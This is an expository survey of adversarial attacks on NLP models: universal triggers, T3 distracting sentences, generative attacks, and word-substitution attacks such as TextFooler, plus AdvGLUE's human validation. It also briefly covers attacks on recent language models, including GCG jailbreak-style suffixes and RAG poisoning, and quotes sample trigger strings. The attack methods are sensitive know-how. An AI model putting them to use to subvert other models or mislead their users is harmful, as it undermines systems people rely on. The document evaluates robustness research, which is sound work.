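The four strings together captured about 1,120 of the 2,455 questions on BiDAF, or 46%. The search accounts for only part of this result. Putting "january 2014" alone in front of the passage captured 28.6% of "when" questions, almost two-thirds of the full trigger's rate. For "why" questions, the words surrounding the target answer account for nearly the whole effect.

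The triggers transferred unevenly to other models. The "who" trigger succeeded on nearly half the questions with BiDAF but on 4.2% with the ELMo model. To make the triggers less specific to one network, Wallace and colleagues trained a second BiDAF model from a different random start and searched against both. The new triggers for "who", "when" and "where" were weaker on the original model but stronger in seven of nine tests on the other three models. The largest gain was for "where" questions on the ELMo model, from 5.9% to 30.7%. For "why" questions, the search returned the same trigger as before.

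The abstract states that triggers cause 72% of "why" questions to receive the answer "to kill american people". This figure comes from a later experiment on the ELMo model, in which Wallace and colleagues deleted words from the BiDAF trigger and queried the ELMo model to find the best shortened version. Removing "known" and the punctuation around it raised the success rate from 49.7% to 72.9% (113 of 155 questions). Deleting any word made the trigger less effective on BiDAF, the model it had been optimised for.

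The 72% figure is therefore real, but it is for the best of several shortened strings on the most susceptible model. It also required access to that model's answers, so it is not pure transfer. With only 155 questions, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, without accounting for the selection of the best string. The same procedure raised the rate for "who" questions on the ELMo model to only 9.5%.

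A success rate for one target answer also misses cases where a trigger pushes the model into a different wrong answer. Chen and Durrett (2020), in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, tested with the published triggers and measured ordinary F1. The score of BERT, a pretrained language model that the trigger search had never used, fell from 76.5 to 59.7 on "why" questions and by 8 to 9 points on the other three types. AddSent hurt BERT much more, with F1 falling from 87.8 on ordinary questions to 39.2 on AddSent's altered examples. A sentence written to resemble one question evidently misleads BERT more than a string meant for all of them. Triggers also performed poorly against BERT in the later T3 experiments.

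### The habits behind the errors

A trigger contains nothing about the individual passage, so its success must come from a general tendency of the model. Wallace and colleagues looked for that tendency by cutting every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then succeeded on 100% of "who", "when" and "where" questions on BiDAF and 96.0% of "why" questions. The words removed from the questions had been the model's only protection. Without them, it selected a phrase of the right type in the expected surroundings, which the trigger supplied.

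Chen and Durrett's system supports this explanation. It breaks the question and passage into parts and tries to match each part of the question, not only the question word, to a part of the passage. The triggers lowered its F1 by 2.0 to 5.6 points, a smaller drop than BERT's on every question type.

The exact target matters much less than its type. Replacing "donald trump" with "jeff dean" without changing the rest of the trigger lowered the success rate from 48.3% to 40.8%. Equivalent replacements raised the success rate for the other three types, most of all for "why" questions, where it rose to 44.5% with "bomb in the classroom" as the target.

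The words next to the target matter as well. To find out whether they were simply words that often occur beside answers in SQuAD, Wallace and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each nearby word $w$ and question type $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

A high value means the word appears near answers to that type of question more often than expected by chance. "Because" had the highest value of any word before "why" answers, and it is in the trigger. But "how", which the search put in the "who" triggers, never occurs within four words before a "who" answer. The team then built 20 strings per type from the ten highest-scoring words. The best of these captured 25.5% of "who" questions, 29.1% of "when" questions, 19.9% of "where" questions and none of the "why" questions, so word associations explain only a small part of the triggers' success.

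Word associations explain far more in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the single word "no", which has a high association score, cut one model's accuracy from about 89% to 2% on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first. The triggers for that task mainly exposed a flaw in the training data, while the SQuAD triggers depend on something less simple.

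The triggers' success depends partly on word order. Randomly shuffling the words around the target reduced the average success of the "why" trigger from 31.6% to 1.7%, though the "where" trigger fell only from 42.9% to 34.8%. Moving the trigger from the start of the passage to the end slightly raised the success of the "why" trigger, to 37.4%, but reduced that of the "who" trigger from 34.4% to 13.5%.

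### Savings and limits

Once a trigger exists, a tester can add it to a million passages without further writing or searching, and without running the model first. Validity is also easy to check. The string contains no information about Tesla or any other subject, so a person who reads it once can judge that it answers hardly any of the questions. The exceptions are questions whose correct answer happens to be the target. If the recorded answer to a "where" question is "New York", the attack would count as successful even though the model was right, but a program can find and remove such cases by comparing strings. Triggers also avoid the changes of meaning that limited Ebrahimi and colleagues when they replaced words in film reviews. Once they allowed only close substitutes, they could make just 41 adversarial examples, from 2% of the reviews their model had classified correctly.

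The 2,455 altered passages contain only four different additions, so the test thoroughly measures sensitivity to those four strings but hardly measures sensitivity to other distractions. It also covers less than a quarter of the development set. It leaves out "what" questions, which can ask for almost any type of answer, so a single target would suit few of them. *UniC-RAG* (2025), which targets systems that retrieve documents before answering, takes a middle course by grouping the questions into clusters and optimising one adversarial text for each cluster.

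The search needs gradients, and therefore white-box access to at least one model. The strings also look strange. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal Adversarial Triggers* that simple heuristics can easily detect them, and try to make them more natural. Their program accepts only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalises strings to which the language model GPT-2 assigns low probability. They tested it on film reviews, not on question answering. One trigger it produced, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is good English, and the best triggers of this kind cut a classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 4%.

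However, those words also judge the film, so a person who reads a favourable review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage" may reasonably doubt that it is favourable. Wallace and colleagues had barred sentiment words for this reason, and their search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which is meaningless but does not change the correct label. A natural trigger for question answering would face a similar difficulty if it made a claim relevant to the question. CatAttack, a later method, used language models to find plain English triggers for reasoning models. These triggers avoid the difficulty because they are irrelevant to the problem being solved.

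### Triggers against language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of the original search on language models have mostly found weak effects. *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models* (2025) ran it on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, with four-token strings placed after the question. Accuracy fell by 8 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and by 16 on PIQA, which asks which of two ways of doing a physical task will work. Without the trigger, the model scored 65% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%, so the trigger removed all of its advantage over chance.

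Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, ran the same search on the same model with the same string length, and accuracy fell by about 2 points on each set. They trained one string for five tasks at once, and the search returned "ULEand Progress.Cursors". When the prompt contained no worked examples, the accuracy changes they report for their own method are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that they tested 128 questions per task. A loss of 2 points would then be two or three questions, too few to distinguish from no effect. Their own method, which optimises a blend of words and then converts it to actual words, lowered accuracy by 16 points on BoolQ and 6 on PIQA.

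*Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using nine sets of questions and tasks. Triggers from the 2019 search raised the average score by 0.4 points. GCG, a later gradient-guided search designed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, lowered it by 24.3 points, so fixed strings can still lower scores substantially.

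Wu and colleagues' own method lowered the average by 40.2 points, without gradients from the attacked model or any recorded answers. It notes the token $\hat y$ with which the model would most probably begin its reply to an instruction $u$, then scores a candidate string $z$ by how much less probable that token becomes when $z$ follows the instruction:

$$r(z;u) = \log p(\hat y \mid u) - \log p(\hat y \mid u + z)$$

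A small language model generates the strings and is trained on their scores. The program then generates one string for each of 14,824 instructions, picks the highest-scoring string, and adds it unchanged to every test question. The average loss ranged from 20.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B to 66.5 on Qwen2.5-7B.

It is less clear that these are valid adversarial examples. Three annotators reviewed 1,000 of the failures and found that well-formed wrong answers were the most common kind only for Llama. Qwen mostly gave drastically shortened replies, Mistral long, off-task ones, and Gemma replies that did not use the required format. If a string reads as an instruction, a model could produce all of these failures by following it. Handwritten instructions about things like length and format lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, by 34.3 points in the same comparison. Wu and colleagues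 plan to share their strings only with vetted researchers, so other readers cannot check whether a person shown the strings would still give the recorded answers.

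## T3: optimising a distracting sentence with gradients

A trigger has to work on every question of its type, so it cannot exploit the details of any one question. AddSent exploits those details by building its sentence from the question's own words, but it needs crowdworkers to correct the sentence. In *T3* (2020), Boxin Wang and colleagues tried to fit a sentence to each question without crowdworkers. Their program chooses the words using gradients from the model under attack, then adds the sentence to the end of the passage without changing anything else.

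### From question to added sentence

The paper's main example is the question "Who ended the series in 1989?", which refers to the BBC's *Doctor Who*. According to the passage, BBC controller Jonathan Powell suspended production that year, and the model correctly answers "Jonathan Powell".

The program first turns the question into a plain statement, called a seed. Language-processing software splits the question into a verb and the phrases that belong to it. Handwritten rules delete the phrase with the question word, and the program puts a wrong answer in its place. If the attacker has chosen "Donald Trump", the seed is "Donald Trump ended the series in 1989." The seed is not yet a valid distracting sentence, because it answers the question and contradicts the passage. AddSent avoids this problem by altering the question before turning it into a statement, while T3 makes its alterations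 in later steps.

The second step turns the seed into a list of numbers. A parser arranges the sentence as a tree with the verb "ended" at the root, "Trump" and "series" attached to the verb, and "Donald" attached to "Trump". The encoder half of a neural network called a tree autoencoder then combines the words into one list of numbers, working from the outermost words up to the root. The decoder half works back down, picking a word at each point in the tree based on its internal state, the word above and the grammatical relation between the two positions. The team trained the network on 500,000 Yelp reviews to reproduce its input sentences, so an unchanged encoding should decode to something close to the seed.

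The third step shifts the encoding. Let $z$ be the encoding of the seed and $\delta$ the shift. The program looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert\delta\rVert + c\, f(z+\delta)$$

The first term keeps the shift small, so the new sentence stays close to the seed. The function $f$ measures how far the model is from giving the answer the attacker wants, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to the first term.

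SQuAD models give each word one score as the possible start of the answer and another as its possible end. Write $Z_1(i)$ and $Z_2(i)$ for the two scores of word $i$ when the decoded sentence follows the passage, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the first and last words of the wanted answer. Then

$$f = \sum_{j=1}^{2}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t_j} Z_j(i) - Z_j(t_j),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is positive as long as some other word outscores the wanted one. Suppose "Jonathan" scores 9 as the start of the answer and "Donald" scores 6. The term for the start is 3, and the program can reduce it by shifting the encoding until "Donald" leads. The constant $\kappa$ limits how far a larger lead can lower the term. If $\kappa$ is 0, the term stops falling once the two scores are equal, and the program can then lower the objective only by making the shift smaller. The form of the objective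 comes from an earlier attack on image classifiers.

Gradient descent needs the model's scores to change smoothly with the shift, but the decoder picks whole words, and a tiny shift usually doesn't change its choice. During the search, the program therefore gives the model a weighted blend of possible words at each position and gradually sharpens the blend until almost all the weight is on one word. The search takes up to 100 steps.

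In the last step, the decoder picks the words, keeping the name fixed while the others change. Here it produces "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988", and the model's answer changes to "Donald Trump". The program also compares the new sentence with the sentence in the passage that contains the correct answer. If the two share a word, the search continues, and if it reaches its step limit without removing the overlap, the attack counts as a failure.

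This example comes from the sentence-level version, which shifts only the list of numbers at the root. Every word depends on that list, so the words change together. The word-level version gives each word its own shift, which makes the attack stronger but the English worse. For the question "What did he do to his feet at night?" it produced "She did for her ft in evening Donald Trump." Crowdworkers comparing pairs of sentences from the two versions gave 69.5% of their votes to the sentence-level one.

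The attacker can also choose between two goals. With a target answer, the attacker fixes a wrong answer in advance, such as "Donald Trump", and the program may change only the words around it. With a target position, the attack succeeds if the model selects whatever words are at a certain place in the added sentence, and the program may rewrite those words too. For a question about how many other contestants a company beat to win a free advertisement, the position attack produced "The company, that had their ad shown for free ad two", although nobody had chosen "two" in advance.

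### Results on 1,000 SQuAD questions

The team tested T3 by attacking BiDAF and BERT on the 1,000 questions that Jia and Liang had used. The table gives F1 scores for the word-level version. It also covers transfer, in which the team tested sentences optimised against one model on another.

| Sentences optimised against | Goal | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 88.6 | 70.6 |
| The tested model | position | 33.2 | 17.6 |
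| The tested model | answer | 47.3 | 23.6 |
| Another model of the same architecture | position | 36.4 | 22.5 |
| Another model of the same architecture | answer | 49.0 | 24.1 |
| A model of the other architecture | position | 57.6 | 34.5 |
| A model of the other architecture | answer | 55.9 | 34.2 |
| AddSent, for comparison | | 52.6 | 32.0 |

With full access to BERT, T3 reduced performance more than AddSent did for either goal. The position attack was stronger, probably because the program can change more words. Sentences optimised on a different architecture reduced performance less than AddSent did in all four comparisons. A tester who can't see inside a model, and has no similar model to work on, would therefore do better with Jia and Liang's released sentences.

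T3's sentences transferred better than AddAny's strings, which kept only about a third of their effect on other models. Position-attack sentences made on BiDAF kept 56% of their effect when tested on BERT, and those made on BERT kept 68% on BiDAF. T3's sentences probably transfer better because T3 starts from a statement that resembles the question, and such statements mislead many models.

The team based its conclusion that BERT is insecure partly on the model's 55.4-point drop, which was slightly larger than BiDAF's 53.0. But BERT started with a higher score, and its score under attack was still almost twice BiDAF's.

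T3's advantage over universal triggers is largest when the attacker wants one particular answer. The word-level version made BERT return exactly the targeted answer on 43.4% of the questions and the sentence-level version on 32.1%, while triggers did so on 1.4%. On BiDAF the figures were 71.2%, 53.3% and 21.2%. The comparison favours T3 because it runs a new search for every question, whereas each trigger is used for a whole question type. The 1,000 questions are also a random sample of the whole development set, but Wallace and colleagues made triggers for only four question types, which cover less than a quarter of it.

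Much of T3's strength comes from its handwritten rules. The team tried three kinds of seed for the position attack on BERT, with the same limit on optimisation steps. F1 fell to 33.2 when the seed was a statement made from the question, to 55.2 when it was an altered copy of the answer sentence, and only to 74.4 when it was a random sentence with a false answer attached. The last two attacks are weaker than AddSent, so gradients alone do not make a good distracting sentence.

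The tree structure also makes the attack stronger. When the team replaced the tree autoencoder with an ordinary one that generates text from left to right, BiDAF's F1 under the position attack was 57.5, compared with 34.0 for sentence-level T3 and 17.6 for word-level T3. The ordinary autoencoder was worse at reproducing sentences in the first place.

The position of the added sentence mattered less. A second BERT model had an F1 of 36.4 with the word-level sentences at the end of the passage and 36.3 with them at the beginning. The sentences were somewhat less effective in the middle (43.4), which the team took as a sign that BERT attends more to the two ends of a text.

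### Whether the earlier attacks scale

*T3* describes Jia and Liang's distracting sentences as manually constructed. It then calls earlier heuristic attacks, which rely on hand-designed rules and search strategies, "in general not scalable".

The criticism is correct for AddSent, but only because crowdworkers do the final step. Jia and Liang ran the other steps on SQuAD's entire training set, which has more than 87,000 questions.

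The criticism does not fit AddAny, which needs no human work per example. AddAny is slow, with up to about 5,400 queries per question, but T3 also has to run the model many times. Each step runs the model forwards and then backwards to obtain the gradient, and T3 also has to search for good values of $c$ and $\kappa$. Trying ten settings at 100 steps each would take 1,000 steps per question. This is fewer than AddAny's maximum number of queries, but T3 requires white-box access, and its search starts again for every question and every new model.

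T3 also involves some human work. People wrote the rules that turn questions into statements and picked the target answers. The team then recruited 533 crowdworkers to evaluate the output. Of these, 28 compared the quality of 600 sentence pairs, and 505 answered questions or judged reviews. None of this work has to grow with the number of examples, so T3 is scalable in the sense used here.

The T3 team's own question-answering test was no larger than Jia and Liang's. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence of scale in *TASA*. They ran T3's published code on all 10,570 questions in the SQuAD development set as a comparison for their own attack. The code produced 9,622 adversarial examples for BERT without anyone editing the output.

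Those examples were much weaker than the original results would suggest. BERT's F1 fell from 88.2 to 78.9, and SpanBERT's, a larger relative, from 94.0 to 82.1. Cao and colleagues ran the code in a black-box setting, without access to the attacked model's internal values, and note that their configuration differed considerably from the original ones. Even so, BERT's loss of 9 points is far smaller than the 31 to 33 points the T3 team measured for sentences from a different architecture.

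On the released AddSent data, the same BERT model scored 64.6. If 1,000 of its 3,560 items are unaltered originals, as the identifiers suggest, and BERT scored about 88 on them, its score on the altered items was about 55. AddSent was therefore clearly the stronger attack in this comparison, though it covered far fewer questions.

### Whether the recorded answers still hold

In AddSent, three crowdworkers checked each edited sentence for contradictions. T3's only safeguard is the word comparison in its last step, which ignores meaning, so it can accept a sentence that answers the question and reject one that doesn't. "Donald Trump cancelled Doctor Who" would pass because it shares no word with the sentence about Jonathan Powell, but it gives the question a second answer. "Donald Trump moved to Ohio in May" is harmless but would fail because it shares the word "in" with that sentence.

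The program doesn't seem to have applied the rule strictly either. "Donald Trump ends a program on 1988" shares the word "a" with the answer sentence. Perhaps minor words don't count, but other printed examples share more. Both sentences contain "networks" for a question about which network regained the ratings lead in 1984, and both contain "majority rule" for the question "Why is majority rule used?".

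Some of the output comes close to answering the question. For the question "What does pharmacy legislation mandate?", the program added "Parmacy legislation ratify no action free" after a passage on pharmacies. With the spelling corrected, the sentence is about the same legislation and uses a verb close in meaning to "mandate". AddSent's first step is meant to prevent such cases.

To test whether people could still answer correctly, the T3 team gave crowdworkers 100 original and 100 altered SQuAD examples and took the majority answer. The human F1 score was 91.0 on the originals, 81.8 with sentence-level T3 and 82.9 with word-level T3, a loss of 8 to 9 points. The team called this superior to AddSent, which had lowered human scores by about 14%.

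That comparison is misleading, because the AddSent figure is a worst case over several sentences. AddOneSent, which like T3 adds a single sentence, lowered human scores by 3.4 points. By that measure, T3 affected readers more than the older method, though 100 questions are too few to be sure. If each answer counts as right or wrong and the two sets are independent, the margin of error on a difference of 8 points is about 9 points. Using the same questions in both sets would narrow it somewhat.

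The team offers another explanation for the human errors. Most of the wrong answers did not come from the added sentence, and when answers tied for the most votes, the team picked one at random. Choosing the tied answer closest to the recorded one raised the word-level score from 82.9 to 89.2. The same change would probably raise the score on the original examples too, but the paper doesn't report that figure. The 89.2 therefore can't be compared with the 91.0, and it is unclear how much of the loss the ties explain.

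Cao and colleagues tested validity more directly by showing 63 annotators examples made from 150 SQuAD questions and asking whether the recorded answer was true, false or impossible to determine from the passage. The annotators confirmed the answer in 85.9% (±3.3 percentage points) of T3's cases. This was the highest rate of the three attacks in the study, as one would expect, since T3 leaves the original passage unchanged. The other two attacks, which replace words in the passage, scored about 80%. The annotators ranked T3's text as the worst of the three, though.

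The remaining 14% is large compared with the effect of the attack. In the same rerun, BERT's exact-match score fell by 9.3 percentage points, from 80.9% to 71.6%. Invalid examples could in principle account for the entire drop.

They probably account for less, because annotators also reject answers that were wrong before any attack, and the study had no unaltered examples for comparison. For example, the sample question on the annotation form is "When did Luther and his wife live?" and the answer given is "The Black Cloister", a former monastery. An attentive annotator could reject that answer regardless of which sentence followed the passage.

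T3 can also rewrite an existing sentence instead of adding a new one, but this is more likely to produce invalid examples. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used T3 this way on question-sentence pairs from SQuAD. Filtering the examples for transfer, similarity to the original and annotator agreement reduced the attack's success rate from 96.4% to 7.6%.

### A generator that writes attacks from scratch

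T3 needs an existing passage and question, and it optimises each sentence separately. Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, moved the optimisation into training. Once trained, their generator can produce new adversarial texts without a starting text, a new search or further access to the model under attack. They attacked text classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive or negative.

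The generator is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder learns to turn a review into a list of numbers, and training pushes these lists to resemble random noise. Its decoder learns to turn such a list and a chosen class back into a review. After training, the decoder can turn random numbers and the class "positive" into a new review that is supposed to be positive.

Ren and colleagues trained the generator towards three goals at once. It had to reproduce real reviews, make the classifier choose the wrong class, and fool two other networks called discriminators. The second goal requires the classifier's gradients during training. Each discriminator learned to tell real reviews of one class from generated ones. The discriminators replace a human check, because a person will probably read a generated text as positive if it closely resembles real positive reviews.

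Training the generator took about one hour on short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and about three hours on longer ones from IMDB. Once trained, it rewrote each review in 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.05 and 0.7 seconds for the two older methods in the speed test. The generator would therefore take about four hours to rewrite a million reviews.

Ren and colleagues generated a million texts to test how repetitive the generator's output was. They counted a text as unique if no other text contained more than about four-fifths of its four-word sequences, and over 70% of the texts met this standard. The Rotten Tomatoes set has only 10,662 reviews, so an attack that alters existing reviews would have to make many versions of each one to reach a million.

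To measure validity, they read 100 randomly chosen texts for each setting. The table shows the effect of the discriminators.

| Reviews | Discriminators | Classifier chose the wrong class | Valid on reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% |

Without the discriminators, the attack success rate was slightly higher but most of the texts were no longer valid, so a tester who looked only at the success rate would have chosen the worse generator. The easiest way to make a classifier label a supposedly positive review negative is to add words like "bad", but these make the review actually negative, so the label is correct.

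Even with the discriminators, about a quarter of the texts were invalid. For the Rotten Tomatoes generator, the Wilson interval for the valid share is 66% to 82%, so a million texts would include between 180,000 and 340,000 invalid ones. Finding these would require reading the texts or trusting another model to do so.

Ren and colleagues also added several thousand of the generated texts to the classifier's training set. Its accuracy on further texts from the generator rose from zero to over 90%, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews held steady. They did not test the retrained classifier on other attacks. The protection may not carry over to them, since BiDAF failed on AddSentMod after similar training on AddSent.

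A generator of this kind would be harder to build for question answering. A film review has one of two labels, and a discriminator can learn each label from thousands of real reviews. For question answering, the generator would have to produce a passage, a question and an answer that fit together, and the discriminator would have to judge whether the answer is correct, which is the same task the model is being tested on.

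## Adversarial GLUE: human checks on automatic attacks

AddSent, AddAny, universal triggers and T3 all add text to a passage and leave the original words unchanged. Many other attacks replace some of the original words. They need no rules for turning questions into statements, and they work on almost any language task. They are also more likely to make the recorded answer wrong, because they edit the words it depends on. In 2021, Wang and colleagues ran several of these attacks, along with T3, and paid trained annotators to read the results. Their test set, Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE), comes with detailed figures on how much of the output people accepted.

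### Replacing words until the answer flips

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is a typical word-replacement attack. It needs only black-box access to a model, as long as the model returns its confidence with its answer.

The program begins by ranking the words by influence. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the model's confidence in the correct label $Y$ for a text $X$. The program deletes each word $w_i$ in turn and records the drop in confidence:

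$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If a model is 95% confident that a film review is negative, and only 60% confident after the word "contrived" is deleted, that word scores 0.35. If deleting a word changes the model's answer, the program also adds the model's rise in confidence in the new label to the word's score. The program skips function words such as "the" and "when".

The program then takes the most influential word, looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms, and keeps those that are the same part of speech. It substitutes each one into the text, and a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the old and new texts into lists of numbers so that the program can discard candidates that move the text too far from the original. If any remaining candidate changes the target model's answer, the attack has succeeded, and the program picks the successful candidate whose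 text is closest to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the target model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

One film review complained of "contrived situations" and characters "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier relabelled the review as positive. On IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. The attack needed 1,134 queries per review and no human work.

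BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), instead takes its replacements from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. The program gives BERT the sentence and uses its top predictions for each position as candidates. The original word stays visible, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. A single run of BERT supplies candidates for the whole text, and the attack needed only 454 queries per IMDB review. BERT's predictions suit the context but may not be synonyms, and they often include antonyms. Li, Ma and colleagues used a dictionary to remove the antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers.

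TextBugger, by Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), mostly misspells words. It can insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, or substitute a similar-looking character, as in "fo0lish". It can also replace the whole word with a similar one. The program tries all five edits on an influential word and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. Models with a fixed vocabulary treat a misspelling as an unknown word, but people can usually still tell what was meant.

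All three attacks rely on a computed similarity score to keep the label correct, but a small change can make the label wrong and still score as similar. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from a description of a running kid. If an attack changes "kid" to "girl", the sentence no longer follows from the description, so a model is right to change its answer.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below their proposed minimum of 4. In one review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When they raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the attack's success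 rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Their standard is stricter than validity, though, since a clumsy edit can alter a review's meaning and still leave it clearly positive.

### Fourteen attacks and five annotators

GLUE is a collection of English-language tasks that researchers used to compare models in the late 2010s. Wang and colleagues made adversarial versions of five of them. QNLI, the closest of the five to question answering, pairs a SQuAD question with one sentence from a passage, and the task is to determine whether the sentence contains the answer.

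Adversarial GLUE uses fourteen attack methods. Five, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, change words. Another five, including T3, rewrite or extend sentences. The other four supply examples that people had written or built from templates, including the AddSent data.

The automatic attacks targeted three proxy models: BERT, its successor RoBERTa, and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Each example then had to pass two automatic filters. The transfer filter kept only examples that fooled all three models. The other filter limited how much the text could change. It rejected word-level examples with more than 15% of their words altered and kept the sentence-level examples with the highest computed similarity to the original.

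Human annotators checked the remaining adversarial examples. For each task, 100 crowdworkers first practised on 20 ordinary examples and saw the correct answer after each one. Those who got at least 85% right could label the adversarial examples, and 41 qualified for QNLI. Five qualified workers labelled each adversarial example, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label.

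One example that passed pairs the question "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" with a sentence that breaks off just before the number, so it doesn't contain the answer. TextBugger put a space in the middle of the word "huge", and all three models classified the sentence as containing the answer.

The table shows results for four attacks on QNLI. The success rate is the share of questions for which the attack produced a successful example, among those the proxy model first answered correctly. It is averaged over the three models. The rate after curation counts only examples that passed every filter.

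| Attack | Success before curation | Success after curation | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | 96.4% | 7.6% | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| TextBugger | 82.5% | 5.9% | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| TextFooler | 67.0% | 2.9% | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| BERT-Attack | 60.5% | 2.7% | 0.14 | 0.53 |

The agreement score is Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label, and $\bar P_e$ is the share expected if everyone had guessed at random with the same overall label frequencies. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The qualified annotators scored 0.68 on ordinary QNLI examples but 0.05, barely above chance, on TextFooler's examples.

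Scores are higher after curation partly because the procedure removes every example on which fewer than four of the five annotators agree. On the curated QNLI examples, a randomly chosen annotator still matched the majority only 85% of the time. That rate would be 80% if four annotators agreed on every example and 100% if all five did, so only about a quarter of the examples had a unanimous vote.

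This procedure isn't scalable in the sense used here, because five people read every example that reaches them. For QNLI, annotators earned $1 per training batch and twice that rate for the main task. If that means $2 for a batch of ten, having all five check one example cost $1 in wages. Since annotators accepted about 30% of the word-level examples, each accepted example cost a little over $3.

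### What the 90% figure counts

According to the abstract of *Adversarial GLUE*, around 90% of the generated examples failed by "either changing the original semantic meanings or misleading human annotators". Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) cite this finding in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* as a reason why human annotation is indispensable.

The paper's appendix, which breaks down the removals for the five word-level attacks, doesn't support that reading. The averages per 1,000 successful examples on QNLI are as follows.

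| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three proxy models | 636 | 364 |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 185 | 179 |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 92 | 87 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 33 | 54 |

The curation removed about 95% of the 1,000 examples. Automatic filters removed 821 before any annotator read them, and annotators rejected another 125. The annotators agreed that the label had changed in only 33 cases. The other four tasks were similar, with automatic filters removing between 77% and 85% of the examples on average and annotators removing between 10% and 14%. The 90% figure therefore measures how many examples were removed, not how many were invalid.

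An adversarial example that fails to transfer to other models may still be valid. When Jin and colleagues gave two other classifiers IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT, those classifiers were still 84% to 85% accurate. *Elephant in the Room*, a 2020 comparison of attacks, rated TextFooler the best method overall for text quality but found that TextFooler's examples transferred worst.

Of every 1,000 QNLI examples, annotators saw 179 and rejected 125, which is 70% of those they saw and 12.5% of the total. On the other tasks they rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they saw. Nobody knows how they would have judged the rest, so it would be wrong to conclude that only 12.5% of the QNLI examples were bad.

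The transfer filter may even have raised the share of invalid examples. If an edit changes the correct answer, competent models should all change their answers too, and the example will pass as one that fools all three. The limit on changed words probably lowered that share, since heavily edited text is more likely to have lost its original meaning.

The annotators' own errors matter as well. On ordinary QNLI examples, a qualified annotator was right 85.6% of the time. If five such people make mistakes independently, the chance that at least four of them choose the correct label is

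$$0.856^5 + 5 \times 0.856^4 \times 0.144 \approx 0.85$$

About 15% of unaltered examples would therefore fail the same test. This is far below 70%, so the attacks did real damage, but the rejection rate somewhat overstates it.

The appendix has no such breakdown for T3, so it is unknown how many of its examples people rejected.

### Estimates from film reviews

Studies of sentiment classifiers have found much higher validity. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people examples from nine word-level attacks. Participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of unaltered ones. If they misread altered and unaltered reviews equally often, about 22% of the altered ones had changed sentiment. The same calculation gives about 23% for BERT-Attack and 4% for TextFooler.

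By contrast, annotators rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they read for AdvGLUE's film-review task. Several differences could explain the gap. AdvGLUE had already selected examples for transfer, and it required four matching votes. It also used single sentences, whereas two of the three datasets in the 2023 study consist of longer reviews. In a 200-word review, the unaltered part usually makes the opinion clear. A question paired with one sentence lacks this extra context, so the QNLI results are the better guide for question answering.

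People don't necessarily do better when they choose the replacements themselves. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa classifier by replacing single words in 170 film reviews. The workers saw the model's response after each change and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. Other people then rated the results, along with those of four automatic attacks on the same reviews.

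| | Crowdworkers | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews on which the model's answer flipped | 48.8% | 99.4% |
| Successful examples that kept their sentiment | 58% | 93% |
| Average queries per successful, valid example | 10.9 | 515 |

Among successful examples that kept their sentiment, the study found no significant difference in naturalness between the human edits and those of any automatic attack, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate difference. The crowdworkers needed far fewer queries, but they took an average of 111 minutes to edit four reviews. Fewer than a third of their attempts produced an example that was both successful and valid, so each such example took roughly an hour and a half of human time.

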